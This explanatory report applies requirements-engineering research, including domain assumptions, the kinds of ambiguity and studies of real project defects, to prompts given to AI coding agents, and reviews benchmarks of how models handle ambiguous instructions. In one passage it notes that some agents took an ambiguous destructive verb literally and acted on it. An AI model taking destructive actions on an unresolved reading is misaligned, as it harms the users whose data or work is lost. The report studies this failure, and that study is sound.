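# Requirements engineering lessons for specifying work to AI in natural language

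## What is requirements engineering, and how is a prompt like a requirement?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that studies how people find out what a piece of software should do, write it down, and check that they got it right. The person who wants the software usually isn't the person who builds it, and the two communicate mostly in ordinary language. Since the early 2020s, the builder has often been a large language model, an AI program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including code. The person types an instruction, called a prompt, and gets software back. The prompt now serves part of the purpose that a requirements document used to serve, so roughly fifty years of findings about misunderstood requirements documents may also apply to prompts.

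### What requirements engineers do

*Requirements Engineering*, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's 2000 survey of the field, describes the work as discovering a system's purpose. Engineers identify the stakeholders, the people whose needs the finished work must serve, including those who had no part in writing the instruction. They then record those needs so that others can analyse them and build from them. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a 2024 reference work on accepted practice, divides the job roughly as follows.

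- **Elicitation** is the work of drawing requirements out of people by interviews, observation, examples and prototypes. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook prefer the word to "capture", which suggests that requirements lie about waiting for someone to ask the right question.
- **Analysis** is working out what the collected statements mean, whether they conflict, and whether anyone can build the thing for the money.
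- **Specification** is writing the result down so that an implementer can work from it.
- **Validation** is checking that the specification or the finished software is what people need. Verification is a different check: whether the software conforms to the specification. Software can pass verification and fail validation.
- **Management of change** is keeping the agreement up to date as needs and circumstances shift.

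Engineers go back and forth between these activities, often for as long as the software is in use, rather than completing them in order.

The guide names two main problems in real projects, incompleteness and ambiguity. Requirements are incomplete when some needs never reach the engineers. In a single instruction, this is usually called underspecification, which means that the instruction leaves out something the result must satisfy. Often the missing piece is a tacit requirement, a need that a person does not state because it seems obvious, is hard to put into words or does not come to mind. A statement is ambiguous when a reader can reasonably interpret it in more than one way.

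### Requirements are about the world, not the program

In everyday use, "requirement" covers almost anything a customer might insist on. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, lists seven examples, including a weight limit for the computer, a delivery date, a programming language, and a rule that lift doors should begin to open within half a second of a button press. He then narrows the word to mean a statement of what must be true in the world to satisfy the customer. A specification, in his terms, describes how the program must behave and refers only to things the program can sense or control.

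Jackson's lift shows why the two differ. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor. The program can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Whether the car stops level also depends on facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch low, which is good enough. If a mechanic fits different gear and the car coasts 12 inches, the same program still has no error in it, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor.

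Facts of this kind are called domain assumptions. They concern the world outside the program, and they must hold for a program that meets the specification to satisfy the requirement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, distinguishes domain assumptions from requirements by grammatical mood. A domain assumption is in the indicative and describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it, while a requirement is in the optative, the mood used for wishes.

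Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson joined the three notions in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). With K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, they wrote:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from the statements to its left alone. If the proof needs another fact about the world, that fact belongs in K, where people can examine it.

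*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) reproduces the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson count requirements engineering as finished. First, the customer has accepted every requirement and agreed that together they express everything wanted. Second, people have checked that each domain assumption is true. Third, the specification does not constrain the outside world, mentions only what the program can share in, and does not refer to the future. Fourth, there is a proof that the requirements follow from the domain assumptions and the specification, written K, S ⊢ R. Fifth, there is a proof that K and S do not contradict each other, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

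Few projects come close to meeting this standard, and the first two conditions are informal checks that no proof can replace. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, tell their students to treat the formula as a guideline, because K and R describe the physical world, which no model matches exactly. The formula's practical use is to make people ask what they are assuming.

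### One instruction, worked through

Suppose the manager of a small office gives this instruction: delete the files nobody has used for a year.

- R: nobody loses a file they need.
- S: the program deletes every file whose last-opened date is more than a year old, and no others.
- K: the last-opened date records all use.

If the program deletes a file, then by S the file's last-opened date is more than a year old, and by K nobody has used it for a year. R follows only once we add the assumption that nobody needs a file that has gone unused for a year. The manager assumed this without stating it, and under Zave and Jackson's rule it has to go into K as well.

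The first assumption can be false. Some administrators stop their servers from updating last-opened dates, because writing a new date at every access slows the disk. A price list that the sales staff open every morning may then carry a date from two years ago, and the program will delete it. The program has met S but failed R. Testing against S would not reveal the failure, because a tester who compares the deleted files with their dates would find that the program did exactly what S required.

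The other assumption can fail even when the dates are accurate. An insurance policy may sit untouched for six years and then matter a great deal. "Need" concerns the future, which a specification is not allowed to refer to, so any program for this job has to use the past as a stand-in.

Much more dangerous systems have had the same structure. Godfrey and colleagues describe an airliner that ran off the end of a wet runway. The requirement was that the crew could engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The software allowed it only when sensors detected pulses from turning wheels. The designers had assumed that an aircraft moving on a runway has turning wheels, which is false when it is aquaplaning, as this one was. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde identifies the aircraft as an A320 landing at Warsaw, and says more cautiously that the incident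 might have resulted from that assumption. His own running example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, because the designers assumed this means the driver wants to start. The assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioner also speeds up the engine.

He recommends looking for such cases in advance by supposing that each assumption is wrong and asking what could make it wrong. For the office server, that means asking how someone could use a file without changing its date, which a person who knows the server might be able to answer in a minute.

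Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair the argument when it fails. The engineer can strengthen the specification, for instance by having the program move old files to a holding folder for three months instead of deleting them. The engineer can also strengthen K, by finding out how the server records dates or by switching the recording on and waiting a year. Or the manager can weaken the requirement by accepting that people will sometimes lose a file, so long as they can restore it from a backup. Only the manager should make that last choice, because it changes what counts as success.

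### From developers to coding agents

For most of the field's history, the reader of a specification was a programmer. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, trace how views changed on how much documentation that programmer needed. In 1970 Winston Royce criticised the practice of completing each phase of a project before starting the next, because it meant that nobody experienced the requirements, rather than just analysing them, until testing. In the late 1980s Barry Boehm proposed repeated rounds of risk analysis and prototyping. From the late 1990s, the Agile movement cut requirements down to user stories, short notes on what a user wants to do, and relied on skilled developers to make up for the missing documents.

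Programmers first used language models to complete half-written code. Chat tools then let people describe a whole program in words. By 2025, "vibe coding" had come to mean building software through conversation with a model, often with little attention to the code. The coding agents of 2026 go further. A coding agent is an AI model that works in a loop to finish a software task. It plans a step, uses tools to read or edit files or run commands, checks the result, and tries something else if there was an error. Some teams now write a specification first and have agents build from it.

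Breaux and Singhal expect software development to return to more planning, because building software has become easier and engineers see less of the code, so the effort moves to expressing requirements and checking results. This forecast rests on a literature review that they call neither systematic nor comprehensive, but it does identify what has changed since the Agile years. Agile teams could manage with thin requirements because an experienced developer turned the requests into code, and in agent-based work that developer may no longer be there.

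### What a prompt contains

Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026), in *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, propose treating prompts as lightweight requirements documents that also contain design decisions. They sort a prompt's contents into three categories: what the software should do and how well; general solutions, such as a choice of technology; and specific solutions, such as detailed implementation instructions. In their short example prompt, the user requests a fast, safe and accessible weather page, and also specifies the programming framework, the weather service and where to keep the access key.

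To see how common such mixtures are, the researchers drew 359 opening prompts from DevGPT, a collection of developers' 2023 conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the contents of the prompts, and the researchers reviewed its work. Requirements appeared in 80.8% of the prompts, and 68.8% combined all three kinds of content. Most of the rest were unrelated to coding. Of the 290 prompts about coding, only two stated a requirement and left the solution entirely open.

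The mixing is real, but it was probably less deliberate than the last figure suggests. Asking for code "in Python" already counts as a general solution, and few people ask for code without naming a language. The prompts also come from conversations that developers had linked to code changes, so we can learn little from them about how people without programming experience write. Chakraborty and Steghöfer leave it to future experiments to determine whether the mixing does any harm.

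Their scheme differs from K, S ⊢ R in two ways. They count items such as "drop null values" as requirements, but these describe a program's behaviour, so Zave and Jackson would call them specification. Also, none of the three headings covers K. For example, the weather page is useless unless the weather service has recent data for the user's city, but the prompt doesn't mention this.

The manager's instruction about old files is also a mixture. It refers to use, which the program cannot observe, so it is not a specification. It already prescribes deletion, so it is not quite a requirement either. The SWEBOK guide suggests asking "why?" repeatedly in such cases until the real problem is clear. Perhaps the disk is full, and moving the old files to cheaper storage would work just as well. Whoever receives the instruction has to replace "used" with something a program can read, such as the last-opened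 date, which introduces a domain assumption. An analyst or developer used to do this. When the manager gives the instruction to a coding agent, the model has to do it, so its job includes requirements engineering as well as programming.

### What carries over to an AI implementer

A prompt, like a requirement, is written in natural language, where, as Jackson notes, words like "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker on different days. He asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and an airline's booking system has to be built on some answer, whether a person or a model writes the code. In both cases, the implementer also lacks some of what the author knows. A model can use the prompt and whatever files it can open, but not the manager's memory of last year's argument about the insurance papers.

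Other changes have mixed effects on the need for careful writing in advance. A model can produce a working version in seconds or minutes where a developer took days. This reduces the need, because a person can find out what they want by looking at attempts and rejecting them, and rework is quick. Models also have wide general knowledge. Jackson wanted specifications complete enough that a programmer needed to know nothing about the environment, whereas a model's general knowledge may well include the fact that last-opened dates are unreliable on some servers. It would still have to look up or ask whether they are unreliable on this one. On the other hand, fewer people read the request before it becomes code. An analyst, a developer and a tester each had a chance to say that something looked odd. When an agent works alone, those checks are lost unless the model raises the doubt itself.

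Not all of the field's findings can be assumed to apply to AI. The formula K, S ⊢ R does apply, because it is a matter of logic, and a false assumption breaks the argument no matter who or what wrote the program. Most of the other findings are observations about people, which predict an AI failure only if the same mechanism is at work and an experiment shows the effect. For example, if late corrections are expensive because developers spend weeks rewriting code, that reason no longer applies when a model does the rewriting in an hour. The experiment should ideally give the same model the same task with and without the defect in the instruction and compare the outputs. The result describes only the model tested, so one from 2023 is weak evidence about an agent of 2026 until somebody repeats the experiment.

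## Does ambiguous wording cause failures when people build the software?

The manager's instruction to delete the files "nobody has used for a year" is ambiguous because "used" can mean opened or changed. If it means changed, the sales staff lose their price list, which they read but never edit. The few researchers who have checked wording like this against the defects of real projects found that it did less damage than they expected, though requirements engineers have long regarded it as a main cause of wrong software.

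### The kinds of ambiguity

Later studies take many of their categories from the handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), which is for people who write software requirements or legal contracts. It covers four classes of ambiguity known from linguistics, along with vagueness and a class it adds, language error. Most of the examples below come from the handbook. The alarm and weather display examples come from *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001), and the spam filter example comes from the lecture slides *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007).

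| Kind | How it arises | Requirement | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | Pressing both buttons turns the alarm off. | The alarm now sounding stops; or the system stops raising alarms at all |
| Syntactic | The words fit more than one grammatical structure | The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours. | It shows a forecast for the coming day; or it shows the current weather and goes on doing so for a day |
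| Semantic | The grammar is clear but the logic is not | All lights in the room are connected to a single switch. | One switch works all the lights; or each light has its own |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on context, such as what a pronoun refers to | The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze. | Before the roads freeze; or before the trucks do |
| Vagueness | There are borderline cases and no way to measure them | The system shall have a fast response time. | Two seconds is fast enough; or it is not |
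| Language error | The writer makes a slip in grammar or word order | The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam. | It marks spam but does not delete it; or it marks spam and no other mail |

The classes of ambiguity overlap. Using "and" and "or" in the same sentence, for instance, can create an ambiguity that is both syntactic and semantic. The handbook gives the example of a rule that an aircraft shall raise an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. If being non-friendly is a condition for every alert, a friendly aircraft never raises one. If it applies only to aircraft with unknown missions, a friendly aircraft heading for restricted airspace does raise an alert. English has no convention, as logic does, for which of the two words binds more tightly.

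Logical notation also shows how "all" can be ambiguous. Let x stand for a switch and y for a light. The reading with one shared switch is ∃!x ∀y (x works y), meaning there is exactly one switch that works every light. The other reading is ∀y ∃!x (x works y), meaning each light has exactly one switch that works it. The second formula allows two lights to share a switch, which Berry counts as a third possible meaning.

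The word "only" causes misunderstandings because people place it differently. Strictly, it belongs directly before whatever it limits, but most native English speakers put it before the verb. Berry and colleagues point out that two people understand each other if they both know the rule or both ignore it. Misunderstandings are more likely when one person knows the rule and the other does not.

An attentive reader could question the wording in all of these examples without knowing anything about the project. Kamsties and colleagues distinguish this linguistic ambiguity from ambiguity that only a reader who knows the project's context can see. They repeat an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which the pumps filling a tank must shut off if the water level stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. Because the level varies continuously, "above 100 metres" could refer to the mean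 level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum and did not notice that they had a choice. Under that reading, large, rapid waves can keep the pumps running when the water is dangerously high, because the level keeps dipping below 100 metres. The handbook's writers admit that they had read the sentence the same way, because nobody had told them about the waves.

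Ambiguities that depend on context may well outnumber linguistic ones. In one requirements document that Kamsties and colleagues mention, reviewers reported 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on context.

### When an ambiguity is harmless

A well-known standard for requirements documents calls a specification unambiguous if every requirement in it has only one interpretation. Berry and colleagues reply that no such specification exists, because someone will always read a sentence differently. Alan Davis, who wrote a textbook on requirements, proposed a more practical test: show the sentence to ten people and ask each what it means, though an eleventh may still interpret it differently.

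Ambiguity matters in practice when people who know the context are likely to interpret a sentence differently from one another. Researchers call an ambiguity innocuous, or harmless, when the context leaves only one plausible reading, and nocuous, or potentially harmful, when two or more remain plausible. Even a nocuous ambiguity does not always cause damage, because the reader may pick the meaning the writer intended (Ribeiro, 2016, *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*).

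The sentence "All persons have a unique national insurance number" has the same structure as the one about the lights. Nobody takes it to mean that the whole country shares one number, because everyone knows what such numbers are for. When the handbook replaces "national insurance number" with the nonsense word "qwertyuiop", readers can no longer tell which meaning is intended. The grammar is unchanged, so the reader's knowledge must have made the original sentence harmless.

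People usually apply this knowledge without effort, so they can miss an ambiguity. In subconscious disambiguation, a reader settles on one reading of an ambiguous statement without noticing that there are others. Berry calls the same lapse by a writer subconscious ambiguation, in which someone writes a sentence with two meanings but is aware of only one. If both happen and the reader's meaning differs from the writer's, neither person has a reason to ask a question, and the developers build the wrong thing while believing they followed the requirement.

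Kamsties and colleagues argue that including the question "is this requirement ambiguous?" in a checklist does little good, because the people who most need to answer yes see only one meaning. Translating the requirement into a formal language doesn't solve this either. The translator has to choose a meaning, often without noticing, and may produce a formal statement that is clear but wrong. The customer's experts often can't read the formal version well enough to object.

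Ambiguity is sometimes useful. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen, whom the handbook quotes, thought it helped early in a project because it lets people postpone a conflict until they know what each option would cost. Noticing an ambiguity may also lead an analyst to something the customer has not mentioned.

### Why ambiguity got the blame

Berry and colleagues call unintended ambiguity the Achilles heel of specifications. They describe two programmers who are each confident they understand a requirement but interpret it differently, so the parts they write don't work together. They also cite the consultant Don Gause, who listed unrecognised disambiguation, in which a reader settles on one meaning without noticing that others are possible, among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

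Ambiguous wording could plausibly cause failures, but a plausible explanation and an expert's list do not show how often this happens. Ribeiro, who began from the same concern, acknowledges that nobody had conclusively proved that ambiguity makes projects fail.

The best experimental support comes from controlled studies that Kamsties and colleagues ran with students at two German universities. Students who modeled a requirements document in a specification language detected 9% of the document's ambiguities. Teams of three reviewers inspected the document with a checklist and guided reading, spending 4.5 hours in total. They found 18% of the ambiguities with a general method and 25% with one adapted to the type of system.

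So people overlook most ambiguities, even when they are looking for them, but they may still understand the requirement correctly. In the experiment with specification languages, the students interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, so they misunderstood at most 28%. In a large system, that could still lead to a lot of wrong code. However, the students had less background than a project team would have, and the experiment ended with a model, so there was no finished product in which to trace defects.

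### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, traced the defects in a large data-processing system that a contractor was building, with a mapping component and a rule engine. The project started in December 2007 with an estimate of 10,000 hours. By the time it was cancelled in May 2009, it had taken more than 40,000 hours, or about 21 person-years, and an independent test team had found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

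The researchers first assessed how ambiguous the document was. It contained 279 requirements, written in Dutch. They sampled 102, covering every category, and tested them in three ways.

- Three experienced professionals who had never seen the project spent two and a half days writing down what they thought each requirement meant. They then met to compare their answers, and had to back up any difference with an argument or example. They agreed on 36 requirements, found two meanings for 41 and three meanings for 25. By this test, 66 of the 102 were ambiguous.
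- Two reviewers went through the sample with a checklist based on the Berry handbook and marked 82 requirements as ambiguous. Vagueness was by far the most common type, with 58 requirements, followed by language errors with 32.
- A program that analyses Dutch grammar found more than one possible structure for 94 requirements and failed to analyse seven others. That left one requirement with a single structure.

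The program's count is so high because such software lists word groupings that no person would consider. The panel's 66 is the most useful figure because it counts cases where people actually read the same sentence differently. However, the researchers later judged that in at least one case the panel had only imagined a difference.

De Bruijn and Dekkers then examined the 256 issues the test team had reported, of which 125 were blocking or urgent. They set aside 16 of the 125 that concerned matters such as incomplete documentation. From the remaining 109, they analysed five that looked as if ambiguity had caused them, plus 35 drawn at random. They counted an issue as caused by ambiguity only if it met four conditions: the software satisfied a valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of a different valid reading, the testers did not merely prefer another design, and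 clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

| Cause | Issues | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 | The contractor accepted that the behaviour was wrong |
| Missing requirement | 5 | No requirement covered the matter |
| Feature not found | 3 | The feature existed but the testers did not know about it |
| Not reproducible | 3 | Nobody could make the problem happen again |
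| New feature request | 1 | The testers wanted something that the requirements did not include |
| Ambiguity | 1 | All four conditions held |

The one issue caused by ambiguity concerned speed. A requirement said that batch programs, which process large files in one go, should finish within "a reasonable time frame". The testers thought the programs took too long, and one engineer spent three months making them faster. That work took roughly 550 hours, about 2% of the 30,000-hour overrun. Even afterwards, the contractor did not know what speed would have been acceptable.

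The researchers ruled out ambiguity as the cause of one complaint about keyboard control. The requirement was that people could use the whole application by keyboard as well as by mouse. The testers reported that the keyboard did not work, but the developers had built keyboard control using different keys from those the testers tried. Both groups had understood the requirement in the same way, so the researchers recorded this as a feature that the testers had not found.

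The result is striking because the conditions made the opposite more likely. The testers worked from the original document and had little contact with the developers, so any difference in interpretation should have shown up as an issue. The sample also deliberately included the five most suspicious cases.

De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 issues classified as incorrect implementation and could find no matching requirement for nine of them. The contractor had agreed that the testers' complaints were reasonable and called them bugs. Together with the five missing requirements and the one new feature request, these nine bring the number of issues that the document did not cover to at least 15 of 40. On this evidence, omissions from the document caused far more trouble than ambiguous wording. The researchers did not re-examine the other 14 issues in the same way, so those may still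 include a few cases of ambiguity.

### What the contractor did about it

De Bruijn and Dekkers attribute the low number to the developers' awareness from the beginning that the requirements were unclear. The developers held workshops with the customer, budgeted at 180 hours, to find out what the requirements meant, and drew up a detailed design. The customer never formally approved that design, but the discussions seem to have settled most of the differences. The project's records do not show how much of the overrun came from dealing with unclear text.

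Clearer writing could also have addressed the problem. The researchers spent about half a day rewriting five ambiguous requirements using the handbook's rules, then gave them back to the panel, which now agreed on the meaning of four. The average length grew from 25 words to 46, but the reviewers had no trouble following the longer versions. The fifth still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant prescribing a solution when the customer wanted to leave the choice open. At that pace, rewriting all 279 requirements would take around 28 working days, not counting the time needed to check the new wording with the customer. It is not obvious that this would take less effort than the workshops, in which the customer was already taking part.

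De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a better-looking specification could do more harm, because people who trust it ask fewer questions and its ambiguities are more likely to survive. They did not test this, and a single project with an unusually wary contractor cannot settle it.

### The search for ambiguities that nobody noticed

Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, studied a successful project that had 205 requirements and tested its software continually. According to Ribeiro's account of the study, Philippo examined a random sample of 100 defects, attributed three to ambiguity, and estimated that all three would be very cheap to repair. That share is close to the one in forty from the cancelled project, despite the projects' different outcomes. Daniel Berry, the handbook's first author, co-wrote this study and supervised Ribeiro's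 thesis, so some of the evidence against the received view comes from one of its main proponents.

Ribeiro objected, fairly, that random samples can miss a rare but expensive mistake. In the cancelled project, the researchers sampled 35 of the 104 issues that had not already aroused suspicion, so each issue had about a two-in-three chance of being left out. She therefore read three complete specifications from one company, with 12,054 requirements on 277 pages, and looked only for types of ambiguity that people tend not to notice. She called these persistent ambiguities because a team that is unaware of them won't discuss them, and they can last into the finished software.

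She searched for words that often signal such ambiguities, including "only", "also", "this", "they", "all", and phrases such as "if not", where it can be unclear which condition the writer means. She got 3,015 hits and checked whether each sentence still had more than one plausible meaning in context. She dropped cases that the engineers had evidently discussed or could probably settle from their knowledge of the business. This left 18 ambiguities: 12 in one specification, 2 in another and 4 in the third. She ranked them by how much damage they might do and took the worst to the chief requirements engineer of each project.

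The engineers had time to review four of the 18. They had not noticed the ambiguity in any of the four, but they reported that everyone on the team had read each sentence the same way. No damage had resulted.

Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, describe this work as a determined but unsuccessful attempt to overturn the two earlier results. They conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved interpret a specification the same way, consciously or not.

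That is a broad conclusion to draw from four sentences. The three projects had all succeeded, and the only evidence of how the teams understood the text was their chief engineers' recollections. The company also had unusually good conditions for avoiding misunderstandings. It built the software for its own business, finished the requirements before starting to program, and used teams of 5 to 15 people who talked to each other throughout. Ribeiro herself suggests that people from different countries, companies or professions might settle on different meanings.

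Her method could also miss ambiguities that depend on context, because it searched for linguistic ones. The pump requirement contains no suspicious pronoun or misplaced "only", so a reader would have had to know about the waves to question it. If context-dependent ambiguities are as common as the count of 54 against 4 suggests, the search may have missed the kind most likely to cause an expensive mistake.

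### A sharper prediction

The number of ambiguous sentences in a document is a poor predictor of problems. About two thirds of the requirements in the cancelled project's sample were ambiguous, yet only one of the 40 issues came from ambiguity. A better prediction is that the damage comes from ambiguities nobody notices, since people can manage the ones they do notice.

Noticing an ambiguity helps only if somebody can then say what the writer meant. The contractor knew that "a reasonable time frame" was unclear, never got a usable answer, and spent 550 hours guessing. An unnoticed ambiguity does harm only when the reader interprets it differently from the writer. In Ribeiro's projects the interpretations matched, apparently because the teams shared the same business habits and had discussed the work for months.

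The cancelled project gives reasonable support to the first part of the prediction. The second part is more of an inference. It fits the pump example and the students' misreadings, but none of the project studies found an unnoticed ambiguity that had caused serious problems. Such problems would be most likely where the reader shares little background with the writer and has no chance to ask questions. An AI model working alone from a short prompt is roughly in that position. The outcome should then depend less on how ambiguous the prompt is than on whether the model detects the second meaning and, if it doesn't, which meaning it happens to follow.

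## What do AI models do with ambiguous wording?

AI models often pick one meaning of an ambiguous instruction and act on it. Sometimes they pick the right one by luck. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, includes two such cases. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save rather than send, and GPT-4o took "reconcile" as a request to report rather than to change anything. Neither model showed any sign of noticing the other meaning. In other cases, agents took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and acted on it.

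These anecdotes fit the prediction that ambiguities cause harm when they go unnoticed. To measure how often that happens, researchers have to give models the same task in both clear and ambiguous wording.

### The same task, worded clearly and ambiguously

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 short Python tasks from two existing collections, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. The four versions were lexical, syntactic, semantic and vague. DeepSeek-V3 wrote them and judged whether each one sounded natural, had the intended kind of ambiguity and could lead to a different program. People then spent over 246 hours comparing 1,312 of the versions with the originals, but did not check the other 3,904 this way.

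One ambiguous version asks for a program to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program could return 1, 3, 5, dropping every number that appears twice. It could also return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, keeping the first copy of each. Both are reasonable, but only 1, 3, 5 passes, because the tests come from the original task. A fall in the score therefore shows how often the model's interpretation differed from what the original writer wanted.

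Each model wrote five programs per version. The table covers the HumanEval+ tasks, all of which people had checked. It shows the share of programs that passed every test with clear wording and the change in percentage points with each kind of ambiguity.

| Model and release year | Clear | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 72.7% | −8.8 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −12.6 |
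| CodeLlama (2023) | 33.7% | −4.4 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 76.7% | −8.7 | −31.1 | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (2024) | 69.2% | −6.6 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 81.2% | −4.0 | −2.3 | −7.1 | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 77.7% | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

Across all tasks and models, the average drop was 7.2 points, which probably overstates the effect. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points whatever the kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to ambiguity, but such a uniform drop in a single model looks more like a problem with how GPT-4 handled those prompts. Without those GPT-4 results, the average drop is about 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ambiguity hurts the most advanced models most, but this depends heavily on the results for GPT-4,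 the oldest of the six models.

On the HumanEval+ tasks, vague wording did the most harm, but some of the vague versions are actually underspecified. One original task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and the vague version leaves out the word "odd", which no reader could guess. On BigCodeBench, semantic ambiguity did the most harm, lowering the scores of the five models other than GPT-4 by about six points on average. Syntactic ambiguity lowered their scores by less than two.

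Ambiguous wording lowered the models' correctness, but usually by only a few points. This resembles the German experiments, in which students interpreted most ambiguities correctly.

### Asking a model whether the text is ambiguous

Yang and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether each requirement was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous versions for each kind of ambiguity, but only about half of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. Since each test had as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, flagging every requirement would also be right half the time. On one set of 164 pairs, Claude 3.5 flagged every ambiguous version and, judging by the published figures, about 162 of the clear ones.

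The models did better at explaining an ambiguity. On the checked tasks, Claude 3.5 pointed to the ambiguous words or set out plausible readings in 25% to 70% of cases, depending on the kind of ambiguity and the collection. These explanations are useful to someone who already suspects a problem, but they don't help anyone decide which prompts to worry about.

Letting a model fix the ambiguities it finds can make its code worse. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) told models to find and resolve ambiguities on their own. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the HumanEval+ tasks, and its pass rate fell from 82.0% to 80.1%. People miss ambiguity because they see only one meaning, whereas these models report it too often.

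### Disagreement between samples as a warning

Another approach is to have the model write several programs from the same prompt, run them all on the same inputs, and group those that give the same outputs. If there are two or more groups, the prompt may have more than one reading.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the office manager's instruction to delete the files nobody has used for a year. The files and results below are invented. Programs 1 to 6 use the date a file was last opened, programs 7 to 9 use the date it was last changed, and program 10 deletes a file only if both dates are more than a year old.

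| File | Last opened | Last changed | Programs 1–6 | Programs 7–9 | Program 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | Yesterday | 2 years ago | Keep | Delete | Keep |
| Door-entry log | 2 years ago | Yesterday | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Old brochure | 3 years ago | 3 years ago | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Draft letter | Last week | Last week | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The price list and the log separate the programs into three groups. Researchers often summarise such a split by its semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. Here the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten programs behaved alike, it would be zero.

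The choice of inputs matters, because all ten programs would have agreed if the tester had tried only the brochure and the letter. Disagreement can also come from an ordinary bug. On Yang and colleagues' HumanEval+ tasks, 28% of the pairs of GPT-4 programs differed in which tests they passed when the wording was ambiguous, compared with 14% when it was clear. Comparing programs from different models adds more noise. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, 57% of pairs conflicted under ambiguous wording and 51% under clear wording.

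Still, the method can find real gaps. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of one program, in different programming languages, built with AI help from the same 890-line specification. In the program's colour panel, dragging saturation to zero makes the colour grey whatever the hue, and the specification did not cover what should happen to the hue setting. The Python and Rust versions reset it to zero, while the OCaml and Swift versions kept the old value. The developers noticed the difference and added a rule to keep the old hue.

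### When every sample makes the same mistake

If all ten office programs go by the date last changed, they agree on every file and the entropy is zero, but they all delete the price list. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell that the programs had misinterpreted the manager.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, sampling up to ten programs per task and counting the tasks where all the programs behaved alike and all were wrong. On MBPP, a collection of simple Python tasks, this happened on 10% to 16% of the original tasks and on 23% to 55% of the tasks after other researchers had rewritten them to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The increase was smaller on HumanEval and absent on a collection of competition problems, both of which include worked examples that can make up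 for some of the missing information.

One original MBPP task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either type, but the tests required the largest whole number. Many people would probably have made the same choice as the model, but ten matching programs would falsely reassure someone who wanted the largest whole number.

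More samples help a little, but they cannot reveal a reading that the model never produces. If a model follows a particular reading with probability p, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ, so a reading that turns up one time in ten is absent from ten samples about 35% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 samples to be 95% confident that any reading still unseen has less than a 1% chance of appearing. Generating that many for each of 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for one program per task.

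Asking for formal logic instead of code might reveal more disagreement between outputs. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) reports a case in which 64 medical-device requirements were translated into formal logic through repeated sampling, and 12 of them came out in more than one distinct form. The case doesn't show that code generated from the same requirements would have been consistent.

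These results support the prediction about unnoticed ambiguity more directly than any of the human project studies did. If all the samples share the same wrong reading, there is no disagreement to alert anyone to check the prompt, and a tool that asks the user a question only when samples disagree won't ask one.

### Repairing the wording automatically

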